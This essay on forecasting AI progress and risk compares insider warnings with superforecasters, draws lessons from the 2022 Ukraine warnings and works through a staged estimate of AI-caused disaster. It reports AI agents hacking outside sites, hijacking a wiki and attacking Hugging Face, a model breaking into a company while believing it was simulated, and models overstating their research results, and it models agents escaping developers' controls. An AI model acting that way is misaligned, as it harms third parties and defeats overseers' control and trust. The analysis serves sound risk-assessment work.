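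AI models have improved quickly even on tests designed to be hard for current methods. When ARC Prize launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz.

Mathematicians have also taken up AI quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, with 6% crediting it with a substantial contribution. That is faster than sceptics' accounts of slow adoption would suggest, but a mathematician can start using a chatbot without the reorganisation that a hospital or factory may need.

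Events seem to have changed the panel's views after argument had not. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The superforecasters now expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can affordably outdo most skilled professionals at desk work, in 2047, and the experts expect it in 2050.

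Some of the panel's headline numbers are easy to misread. In the first surveys, the institute asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress when looking back from the end of 2030. News reports presented the 23% result as the chance of rapid progress by then. But someone who thought a quarter of the panel would say "rapid" whatever happened would have answered 25% without believing in rapid progress at all.

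AI systems may soon be a better benchmark for forecasters than other people are. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute reports that the best systems now forecast about as accurately as its superforecasters. But it last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has had to extrapolate from them. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the answer, complains that the institute's blog exaggerated how soon superforecasters expect to lose their lead.

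### Company leaders' predictions

Company leaders have mostly made the opposite mistake and predicted too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a small website that grades prominent predictions about AI, had settled five by early September 2026. It judged only one correct, that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. The other four were Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists, Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

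One hit in five is a poor record, but the site logs the "loudest" predictions, and modest, accurate forecasts rarely get much attention. Its verdicts also don't reflect how close a miss was. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September 2026 even Arvind Narayanan accepted that AI wrote nearly all the code at many software companies, so Amodei was roughly a year early and right about only part of the industry. Hinton's remark was much further off. Altman barely made a prediction, since he wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025.

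In May 2025 Amodei made his best-known forecast about jobs, telling Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years are not over, but nothing like this has happened yet. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's December report. However, the 15 largest technology companies are hiring a smaller share of beginners. People with a year's experience or less made up 15% of their new hires in 2019 and 2023, and about 7% when the LEAP panel considered the question in late 2025. The median expert on the panel expected the share to stay near 7% until 2040. Some panellists blamed AI for the fall and others blamed the wider economy.

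Insiders' optimistic dates fit the incentive argument, but people who build a technology often underestimate how long others will take to adopt it, even when they have nothing to sell. Whichever the cause, readers can correct for it by giving more weight to insiders' claims about what AI will be able to do than to their dates for when it will change the world.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, has published two detailed scenarios. He wrote the first, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, when few people were thinking about chatbots and ChatGPT was more than a year away. It was roughly right in predicting that companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single model by 2023, that chatbots would become popular, and that the age of the AI assistant would arrive in 2026.

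He underestimated some other developments and overestimated others. He expected AI to match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but researchers at Meta built a system that played at a strong human level in 2022. He also described AI-driven propaganda and censorship splitting the internet into separate political territories by 2026, but the actual split has been much smaller. Because he wrote a story with few probabilities, nobody can compute a Brier score for it, and readers who remember only its correct predictions will rate it too highly.

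He wrote that scenario before he joined OpenAI, so the most impressive forecast by a well-known AI insider used no inside information. It is better evidence that thinking hard about public trends is valuable.

The second scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025, after he had left the company. He wrote it with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. In the scenario, AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, progress accelerates dramatically, and signs emerge that the systems' goals are not what their developers intended. Most of its dates have not arrived. It had agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by the middle of 2025, but the best published scores at that time were about 75%. Its figure for research speed has held up better. It had AI help making a leading company's research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, and METR's estimate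 for Anthropic implies a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now collects forecasts from a wider set of people. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

### Automated AI research

The predictions with the largest consequences concern AI that does AI research. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an AI system working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. September 2026 has passed, but it is hard to say whether OpenAI met its goal, because people expect different things of an intern. OpenAI's own figures from that month show that people intervened in most of the longer tasks its agents completed, which is consistent with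 either answer.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a more demanding test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It gave AI models thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method gave, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

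That result is evidence against the expectation that AI would be doing original research by late 2026. But the test covered only one problem, and neither system was its company's newest by the time the results came out. Epoch also tried two newer models, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their better results are weak evidence that they could have invented it. Other researchers will face the same difficulty, because a good test needs a discovery that is important enough to be worth repeating and too recent for the models to have encountered.

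The result also fits METR's estimate better than it first appears. A laboratory can work much faster when AI writes its code and runs its experiments, even if people still come up with all the best ideas. But much of the danger insiders describe depends on AI coming up with the best ideas too.

### Why the scores hardly test forecasts of catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, the people who forecast AI progress best did not agree about the danger. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. The experts' better forecasts on AI benchmarks are therefore a reason to trust them more about AI's abilities, but only a weak reason to adopt their 3% risk estimate over the superforecasters' 0.38%.

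Older evidence suggests that specialists' advantage in forecasting can last within a single subject. When Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made up to 25 years ahead, accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had shown no advantage at short range. By that logic, AI experts' forecasts of AI's abilities in 2035 deserve some extra weight. Whether a very capable AI would kill people is a different question, and nobody has practice forecasting it.

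Capability does affect the danger, as the LEAP panel's forecasts for May and June 2026 illustrate. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. A reader who accepts both figures, thinks rapid progress 25% likely and treats every other case as slow would put the overall chance at 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). If progress turned out to be rapid, they should raise that to 10%. But the panel defines rapid progress as AI that can match the best people at both physical and mental work, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be evidence only about the mental part.

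Waiting will not settle the disagreement over extinction risk. A forecaster who put the risk by 2100 at 0.38% gave survival a 99.62% chance, and one who put it at 3% gave survival a 97% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so humanity's survival to 2100 would only slightly favour the lower estimate.

Forecasts of smaller harms can be tested sooner. The panel also forecast whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 16–18% by then. None of the break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026 came close to that threshold. Because the experts and superforecasters gave such similar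 answers, the outcome will be better evidence of whether both groups were too alarmed, or not alarmed enough, than of which group to believe.

The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by a factor of less than 1.1.

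## What carries over from 2022 to AI

Russia invaded Ukraine less than three months after the White House published its estimate of 175,000 troops, so everyone soon learned that the warnings were right. People deciding today how much to believe AI insiders may never find out whether those insiders are right.

| | Ukraine, 2021–22 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What had to happen | One man had to give an order | Systems that their makers cannot fully predict have to get past several defences |
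| Date of the harm | "Early 2022", then particular days | Usually none |
| What outsiders could check | Troops, tanks and field hospitals | Published test results, a few outside investigations, and traces that AI agents leave on other people's computers |
| When the outcome was known | 24 February 2022 | Possibly never |
| Whom the insiders reported on | An adversary | Their own employers and products |
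| What they could do about it | Warn, send arms, threaten sanctions | Delay the product or stop building it |

### Plans and behaviour

In 2021 Russia had an invasion plan that intelligence agencies could obtain. The AI catastrophes that insiders fear would mostly begin with behaviour that developers had not expected, so there would usually be no plan to obtain. The closest equivalent to an intercept is the reasoning a model writes out, but someone could read it, learn what the model believed, and still miss what was happening. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation while it was breaking into a real company. Messages from Russian troops near the border had the same limitation, because the troops did not know they were likely to fight.

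AI staff who warn about what future models will do are therefore in much the same position as General Milley when he forecast the fall of Kyiv. Their warnings about their employers' decisions are different, because some staff read the memos and attend the meetings about whether to train or release a particular model. If several of them said that executives had decided to release a model that had failed its safety tests, they would deserve about as much trust as the officials who described Russia's plan.

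Outsiders also have a partial substitute for satellite photographs, because AI agents that stray onto the internet leave traces there. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, found signs that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that independent researchers revealed that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki, which OpenAI had reportedly known about for months. But satellites photographed the Russian army before it attacked, whereas these traces appear only after an agent has got out and give no information about models that have stayed inside a company.

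### Warnings without a date

Sceptics in 2022 could mock a predicted invasion date that passed quietly. Most AI warnings name no date, so critics treat each new model that does no great harm as a failed prediction. Scott Alexander, in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, compares this with someone who takes ever larger doses of an untested drug. A friend warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, but each dose proves safe. The person stops listening, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that saying "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" is not a failed prediction.

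The comparison assumes that some dose is lethal, which is true of every drug but disputed for AI. A sceptic can still learn something from it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI never becomes catastrophic, and a 10% chance for each of the next five generations of models that it is the first to be catastrophic. If two generations pass safely, 80% of the original probability remains. The chance that AI is ever catastrophic falls from 50% to 37.5% (0.3 ÷ 0.8), but the chance that the very next generation is the catastrophic one rises from 10% to 12.5%. Safe releases therefore support the sceptics' view of AI in general, but they are not a reason to worry less about the next model.

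False alarms may also make people stop listening. *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for saying that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI first and too early, so others rightly dismiss it and then dismiss later versions out of habit. That is a real risk, but it did not happen in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face drew attention from governments, journalists and the companies themselves, despite years of early alarms about AI escaping human control.

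### Reporting on one's own employer

American intelligence officers reported on a government that could not fire them, whereas employees who warn about an AI company can be fired by it. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They said the company had put its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in after the Hugging Face attack.

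Outsiders don't know what the three shared, so they can't tell which side is right. Either way, the researchers say the company's messages about the case have discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. Charlie Bullock, a legal policy specialist whom Nolan quotes, says California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a concern inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. These are reasons to be cautious about taking the silence of AI staff as reassurance.

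Unlike spies, AI insiders can resign and speak under their own names. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, was due to testify to New York City Council on 5 October beside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Council members could question both sides in public, which nobody could do with the CIA's sources in 2022.

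AI insiders also have a more obvious commercial motive. Before Anthropic's share sale, Senator Bernie Moreno accused its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an "alarmist approach" (Stan, 2026, *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*). The sale raised $81 billion, and the shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That counts against the idea that the alarm was a way of selling shares, though a delay would have been stronger evidence before the sale, when it might have lowered the price.

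The delay also shows how AI insiders can make their own track record harder to judge. Washington could not call off the invasion, so its warning could be checked against what happened. Amodei can hold back Anthropic's models, and if he does and nothing goes wrong, nobody will know whether the danger was real.

### Would a company release something that could ruin it?

Many commentators thought Putin would not order an invasion because the consequences for him would be too severe. People can reassure themselves about AI in a similar way, by thinking that no company would release a system that could ruin it, that no government would allow the release, or that someone would stop in time.

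AI companies have sometimes held back models. In late September, OpenAI delayed one called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's researchers objected and the company listened, whereas Putin's subordinates seem to have told him what he wanted to hear.

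But a company can do harm without releasing anything, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. The argument also assumes that the company would bear the cost of a disaster, and most of it would fall on others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth 1,000 can gain 50 by releasing a model. A disaster would destroy the company and cost everybody else 9,000. If the chance of disaster is p, releasing pays for the company when

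50(1 − p) > 1,000p

which is true whenever p is below 4.8%. If the decision had to cover everyone's losses, the limit would be 0.5% (ignoring the benefits to users). Between those figures, a well-informed and calculating company would take a risk that the public would refuse.

Competition raises the limit further. If holding back would hand a rival business worth 100, releasing pays at any risk below 14.3%. Likewise, the leader in the earlier example needed less confidence to invade because he thought he was already losing Ukraine. A rule that stopped every company at once would bring the limit back to 4.8%, so even a selfish company has a reason to ask for regulation. Lowering it further, to 0.5%, would take rules strict enough to reflect other people's losses, or liability large enough to make the company pay for them.

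Extinction is a partial exception, because executives and their families would die too. But an executive who believes a rival would cause the same disaster anyway has little to lose by going first.

Forecasters in 2022 underestimated how much risk Putin would accept. That mistake is easier to avoid with AI companies because their leaders publish their views. Amodei has called disaster plausible but still opposes a pause, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Outsiders who assume that anyone who believed in such a danger would stop are projecting their own reasoning onto these leaders, an error known as mirror-imaging.

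Misplaced certainty is harder for outsiders to detect. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so whether it stops would depend largely on whether bad news reaches him and whether he believes it. Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accuse management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. If they are right, the companies' leaders may be slower than others to accept such news. Leaders have often been overconfident about new technology. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* notes that American officials expected helicopters and bombing to defeat the Viet Cong, and precision weapons to make the invasion of Iraq easy.

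### Would a government allow it?

The US government has powers over AI companies that it never had over Putin, and officials have begun to use some of them. Nolan reports that California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. After Anthropic insiders warned in September that AI could end humanity, one House Democrat said Congress should "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

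President Trump agreed with President Xi that month to share information about AI dangers. Condon reports that he then told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. Governments compete too, and a president who thinks slowing down means losing to China faces the same kind of choice as the company that fears its rival, with more at stake.

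A government also cannot forbid what it does not know about. In 2022 French and German officials doubted even the detailed briefings they received from an ally that wanted them to act. American officials in 2026 depend largely on companies to report their own failures, and OpenAI took months to disclose the German wiki incident. By early October the company had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. That is a reason to think companies are becoming more open, but it also suggests that regulators had been unaware of a lot.

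One government acting alone is also not enough. If the United States and China each had an independent 80% chance of stopping a dangerous project, the chance that both would do so is only 64%.

### Would someone stop in time?

OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models twice in three months, in July and again in September, so the claim that nobody will ever stop is wrong. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the restart after the second halt on 1 October, and by its dates that halt lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders learned of the pause within days, but of its end about three weeks late.

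Anthropic's delay is longer, and *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. This is encouraging, because if a company slows down only after an accident, that first accident could be a serious one.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people should not count on a small first accident to warn them. AI systems too weak to be dangerous may never do anything clearly alarming, and by the time one makes a competent attempt to escape, people will be used to earlier attempts. The 2026 incidents are evidence against part of this argument, since weak systems did alarm people, but those incidents do not show that the next increase in danger will be as visible.

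An accident also has to make people act. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists three conditions for this. The event must surprise people, they must blame AI for it, and it must turn them against further development instead of making them more enthusiastic about it. The attack on Hugging Face met the first two fairly well, although some people blamed OpenAI's poor precautions more than its agents. Reactions differed on the third, with the companies' critics seeing a reason to slow down and Trump seeing a technology too powerful to let China lead.

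Even a company that intends to stop at the first serious warning sign could stop too late if it is slow to notice the sign. Anthropic, for example, took seven months to discover a break-in.

### Earlier writers on the comparison

*Predicting a global catastrophe*, a forum post published shortly after the invasion, proposes Ukraine as a model for how people would respond to an approaching disaster, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war. It credits Metaculus with a success and notes that only 35% of Ukrainians expected an invasion in a poll taken three days before it. The post advises readers to believe prediction markets that give a catastrophe a high probability, to believe officials who say one is imminent, and to take it very seriously if politicians and billionaires start preparing to survive one. It also says that officials are lying if they are reassuring while markets and billionaires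 are worried, and that readers can ignore pundits without a proven record. Because markets are slow, it warns, a probability above 50% may mean the catastrophe is only a few weeks away.

Commenters objected that nobody should draw such rules from one example, and that a fair test would include false official warnings, such as those about Iraq's weapons. The author replied that the rules also rested on cases such as Chernobyl and Covid, and agreed that checking the false warnings was an excellent idea. Others pointed out that an event happening does not make a 40% forecast of it wrong, and that the Metaculus Prediction was still below 50% on 18 January.

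One commenter also questioned whether markets were slow. Suppose a market asks whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day, will show a zero within ten days. If no zero comes up, a rational price falls gradually from about 65% to 0%, which looks slow only to someone who knows the result. The same reasoning may justify some of the gradual rise before the invasion, but not the fall in late January.

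Two of the rules fail for AI. A market on human extinction cannot work, because nobody would survive to collect. Even a trader certain of extinction would pay nothing for a "Yes" share, so a low price would not be evidence that the risk is low. Wealthy Ukrainians could also protect themselves by leaving, but nobody can escape a worldwide AI catastrophe by moving, so insiders who expect one may stay where they are. Officials who reassure the public are also not necessarily lying. Some of Zelensky's advisers seem to have believed what they said, and Trump may well believe that the danger is a hoax.

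Other writers have looked to Iraq for lessons about AI. They argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the White House unusual freedom to act, and that officials who already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein used it, although Iraq had no part in the attacks. An AI disaster could similarly empower whichever group already has a plan, whether or not the plan addresses what went wrong. Critics reply that American presidents have started other wars without such a shock, and that an AI accident might have no obvious villain, so the public might treat it like a bridge collapse. The second objection is stronger, but it would not hold if people blamed a company or a foreign state for the accident. Iraq is a useful addition to the Ukraine case because governments in 2003 acted on a warning that was wrong, whereas the main danger in Ukraine was disbelief.

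### Which lessons survive

The lesson of 2022 that carries over best is that ruinous consequences may not deter a decision-maker who expects to avoid them, expects others to bear them, or thinks holding back is worse. Forecasters had to guess at Putin's beliefs, but they can read what Amodei has written about his and ask OpenAI's leaders about theirs. The lesson about access also carries over, but readers have to apply it to each claim separately.

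Waiting for better evidence is the 2022 forecasting habit least suited to AI. French military intelligence changed its mind the evening before the invasion, but there may be no comparable last-minute evidence before an AI disaster.

The NATO governments that doubted Russia would invade did better when they agreed to plan for an invasion anyway. Amodei's proposal to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds, unless safety has improved to match, could work similarly. Sceptics who think such models are many years off would give up little by agreeing to it now.

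## Combining insider warnings with outside-view scepticism

AI staff know more than outsiders about their own models, and people with good forecasting records may know more about how the rest of the world will respond. A reader who accepts both claims can combine the two kinds of knowledge into one estimate in five steps. The worked example estimates the probability that, by the end of 2030, AI agents acting against their developers' wishes will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. All its probabilities are illustrative.

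The LEAP panel used the same threshold of harm, and its answers implied a 16–18% chance of an AI-caused disaster of any kind by 2031. The chance of a disaster caused by agents that escape control should be lower, because that is only one kind.

### Step 1: split the risk into stages

Splitting a risk into stages helps because people who disagree about AI mostly disagree about causes and predictions, and a disagreement about causes can be traced to a particular stage. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what leading optimists and pessimists had said on Lex Fridman's podcast and found that they differed mainly on these questions rather than on morals, although podcast guests are not a representative sample.

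Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote a simple formula for misuse. It multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows if they do. For agents that act on their own, misbehaviour takes the place of misuse, and the developers' controls need a stage of their own:

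P(disaster) = P(capability) × P(misbehaviour) × P(failure to contain it) × P(large-scale harm)

Each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened, which matters when the stages share a cause. Keeping the list short also helps, because it leaves fewer relationships to estimate. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that five quantities have ten pairs that might be related, while ten quantities have 45. Most current risk models ignore all of these relationships, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection.

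*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of this kind. It divides the argument into six premises and puts the risk at about 5% by 2070, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought 5% was far too low and suspected the "multiple-stage fallacy", making an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps. Using four conditional stages reduces that danger but does not remove it.

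The stages also have to allow for repeated attempts. Murray and colleagues estimate separately how often an attack begins and how often it succeeds. If developers' controls stop 99% of serious attempts by agents, and agents make 30 such attempts, there is a 26% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.99³⁰). "Failure to contain" therefore has to mean at least one failure, which is much more likely than failure on any one attempt.

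### Step 2: weight people by what they can see

Insiders deserve the most weight on what AI models can do, because they use unreleased models, and almost as much on whether models misbehave, because they can read the test records. On containment, insiders and outside forecasters deserve closer to equal weight, because insiders know their own company's controls but not its rivals'. Whether an attack does $100 billion in damage depends on banks, power companies and governments, and AI staff have no special access to these. Forecasters with scored records have at least practised predicting how institutions behave.

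In the table, the combined figure for each stage is an average of the two groups' estimates, using the weight shown.

| Stage, if the earlier ones have happened | Insiders | Forecasters | Weight on insiders | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents are able to do this much damage | 90% | 50% | 80% | 82% |
| Some agents seriously attempt something that could do it | 60% | 30% | 70% | 51% |
| At least one attempt gets past developers' controls | 30% | 20% | 50% | 25% |
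| The damage reaches the threshold before anyone stops it | 30% | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| All four | 4.9% | 0.3% | | 1.5% |

The weights are judgements too, and the weight on the last stage matters a lot. Giving insiders half the weight there instead of a fifth would raise the total from 1.5% to 2.1%. Readers who trust insiders about everything because they were right about their own models give them that extra weight without noticing, much as people trusted General Milley about Kyiv because American officials were right about the invasion.

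In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants rated only the kinds of risk on which they had relevant knowledge, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. It is harder to show that the right people are judging each stage. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI experts have no track record on artificial general intelligence, because it has not arrived, so their calibration is hard to assess. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that some skilled generalist forecasters could compete with specialists on certain questions, but doubted whether this extended to technical ones, such as how much a given AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. Both findings support dividing the work by stage, but neither shows what the weights should be.

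### Step 3: count shared evidence once

Suppose five insiders estimate the chance of misbehaviour. Four rely on the published investigation of OpenAI's agents and say 70%. The fifth has read another company's test records and says 50%. The average of the five estimates is 66%, but it counts the investigation four times. Counting it once gives the table's figure of 60%, the average of 70% and 50%.

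The forecasters can read the same investigation, so their 30% already reflects it. The gap between their 30% and the insiders' 60% should come only from the unpublished records and from different interpretations of the published ones. If the insiders cannot name anything the forecasters have not seen, the reader has less reason to give them 70% of the weight.

When insiders have independent evidence, the right forecast also depends on what they believed before they saw it. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts with independent evidence both say 25%. A reader should say 10% if both experts started at 50%, but 50% if both started at 10%. It therefore helps to ask insiders what they believed before they joined the company, as well as what they believe now.

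### Step 4: pool the estimates

The table pools the two groups' estimates for each stage and then multiplies the pooled figures. Multiplying each group's figures first and then averaging the results, 4.9% and 0.3%, gives 2.6%. That method would be better if one group were right about every stage, including both misbehaviour and damage, and the other were wrong. Pooling by stage is better if each group is more accurate on different stages, as step 2 assumes.

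The choice of rule matters more when the estimates are further apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, for example, the concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%, so the choice of rule alone changes the answer by a factor of six.

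There are mathematical arguments for both rules. *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows that the geometric rule can give probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric rule gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 100% fixes this, but then the forecast for one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others. *Support for Geometric Pooling* describes a proof that averaging probabilities cannot in general match what a Bayesian would conclude from learning other people's opinions. The proof does not apply to the geometric rule.

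Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* also report that the geometric rule and the median have beaten the plain average on Metaculus questions. This is useful evidence about ordinary forecasts, but the test requires resolved questions, so nobody can run it on existential catastrophes.

For the 20% and the 0.12%, the plain average seems the better starting point. The two groups exchanged arguments and evidence through April and May 2023 and still disagreed, so they probably differed in judgement more than in information. The reader's question is then which group is roughly right. If w is the chance that it is the concerned group, the forecast should be

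20% × w + 0.12% × (1 − w)

Weighting the two views equally gives 10%. A reader who thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right should estimate about 2%. This is close to the result of geometric pooling, but it rests on an explicit judgement about how likely each side is to be right. The reader has to choose w, since no pooling formula determines it.

### Step 5: report a range and what would move it

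The worked example gives about 1.5%, with a range from the forecasters' 0.3% to the insiders' 4.9%. The range is a better summary than the single figure because it shows that the two groups still disagree by a factor of 16. The example also covers only one route to disaster and leaves out deliberate criminal use of AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that models of a few chosen scenarios tend to give a lower bound on the total risk.

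Some observations would move the estimate far more than others. If a new model proved that agents can do $100 billion in damage, the first stage would go from 82% to 100%, but the total would rise only from 1.5% to 1.8%. Insiders' most impressive private evidence could therefore raise this estimate only slightly, although evidence that agents lack the ability could lower it a great deal. The later stages have more room to rise. If investigators found that an agent had deliberately hidden itself on outside computers for months, and this doubled the chance that containment fails to 50%, the total would rise from 1.5% to 2.9%.

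The absence of such news would also be evidence. If the chance of finding a hidden agent by the end of 2027 is 10% and nobody finds one, the estimate should fall to 1.3%. Such a small fall is easy to overlook, so it helps to write down the new estimate in advance.

Choosing the right observation takes research. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change participants' views of AI risk. They also estimated how much each answer would tell people about the chance of human extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the strongest questions in the study that produced the 20% and 0.12% figures was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding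 would bear mainly on the first and third stages of the worked example.

### Rival ways of weighing the same people

Many forecasters would give everyone equal weight. This is simple, averages out random errors and stops the person combining the forecasts from favouring people they know. But the result then depends on who is invited. The Forecasting Research Institute's study had 11 people in each group, so its 10% average partly reflects that split. With 20 sceptics and two concerned people, the average would have been 1.9%.

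Another rule is to defer to whoever has the best scored record, which gives 0.3% in the worked example. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a good case for it. Superforecasters who are too optimistic find out when their forecasts fail, but experts on a danger may not find out that they are too pessimistic. The paper also notes that people who worry about AI tend to worry about apparently unrelated catastrophes, which suggests that temperament explains some of their concern.

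But scoring teaches forecasters little about rare events. Someone who gives 0.1% to each of 100 independent events that each have a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of seeing none of them happen, and would then conclude that 0.1% was fine. In the 2022 tournament, the people with the best scores on short-range questions were no less worried about AI than the others. A good record is a reason to give forecasters extra weight on the last stage, where the questions are most like those they have practised, but only a weak reason to defer to them on all four stages.

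*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety's main ideas were also the least concerned. Learning about the dangers may make people worry, or worried people may read more about them. The results fit both explanations, so they are a poor basis for deciding how much weight to give people who have studied AI safety.

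Some readers may prefer to trust their own model of how AI will develop. In 2022, trusting his own model worked for Clay Graubard, who had a theory of what each side wanted and beat Metaculus. It failed for Edward Luttwak, even though his troop count was correct. Both men had good reasons for their forecasts. A sensible compromise is to treat one's own model as another forecast in the pool, with the weight one would give a stranger's forecast based on the same evidence and track record. People who think their own model deserves 90% of the weight should consider whether other forecasters would think the same of theirs.

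Some people refuse to put numbers on unprecedented events at all. The strongest version of this view, which Tetlock and colleagues call radical scepticism, holds that small errors grow so quickly that nobody can forecast world politics decades ahead. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge an additional problem with AI risk models. Nobody can check them against the catastrophes they describe, and extra detail may only make them look more accurate than they are.

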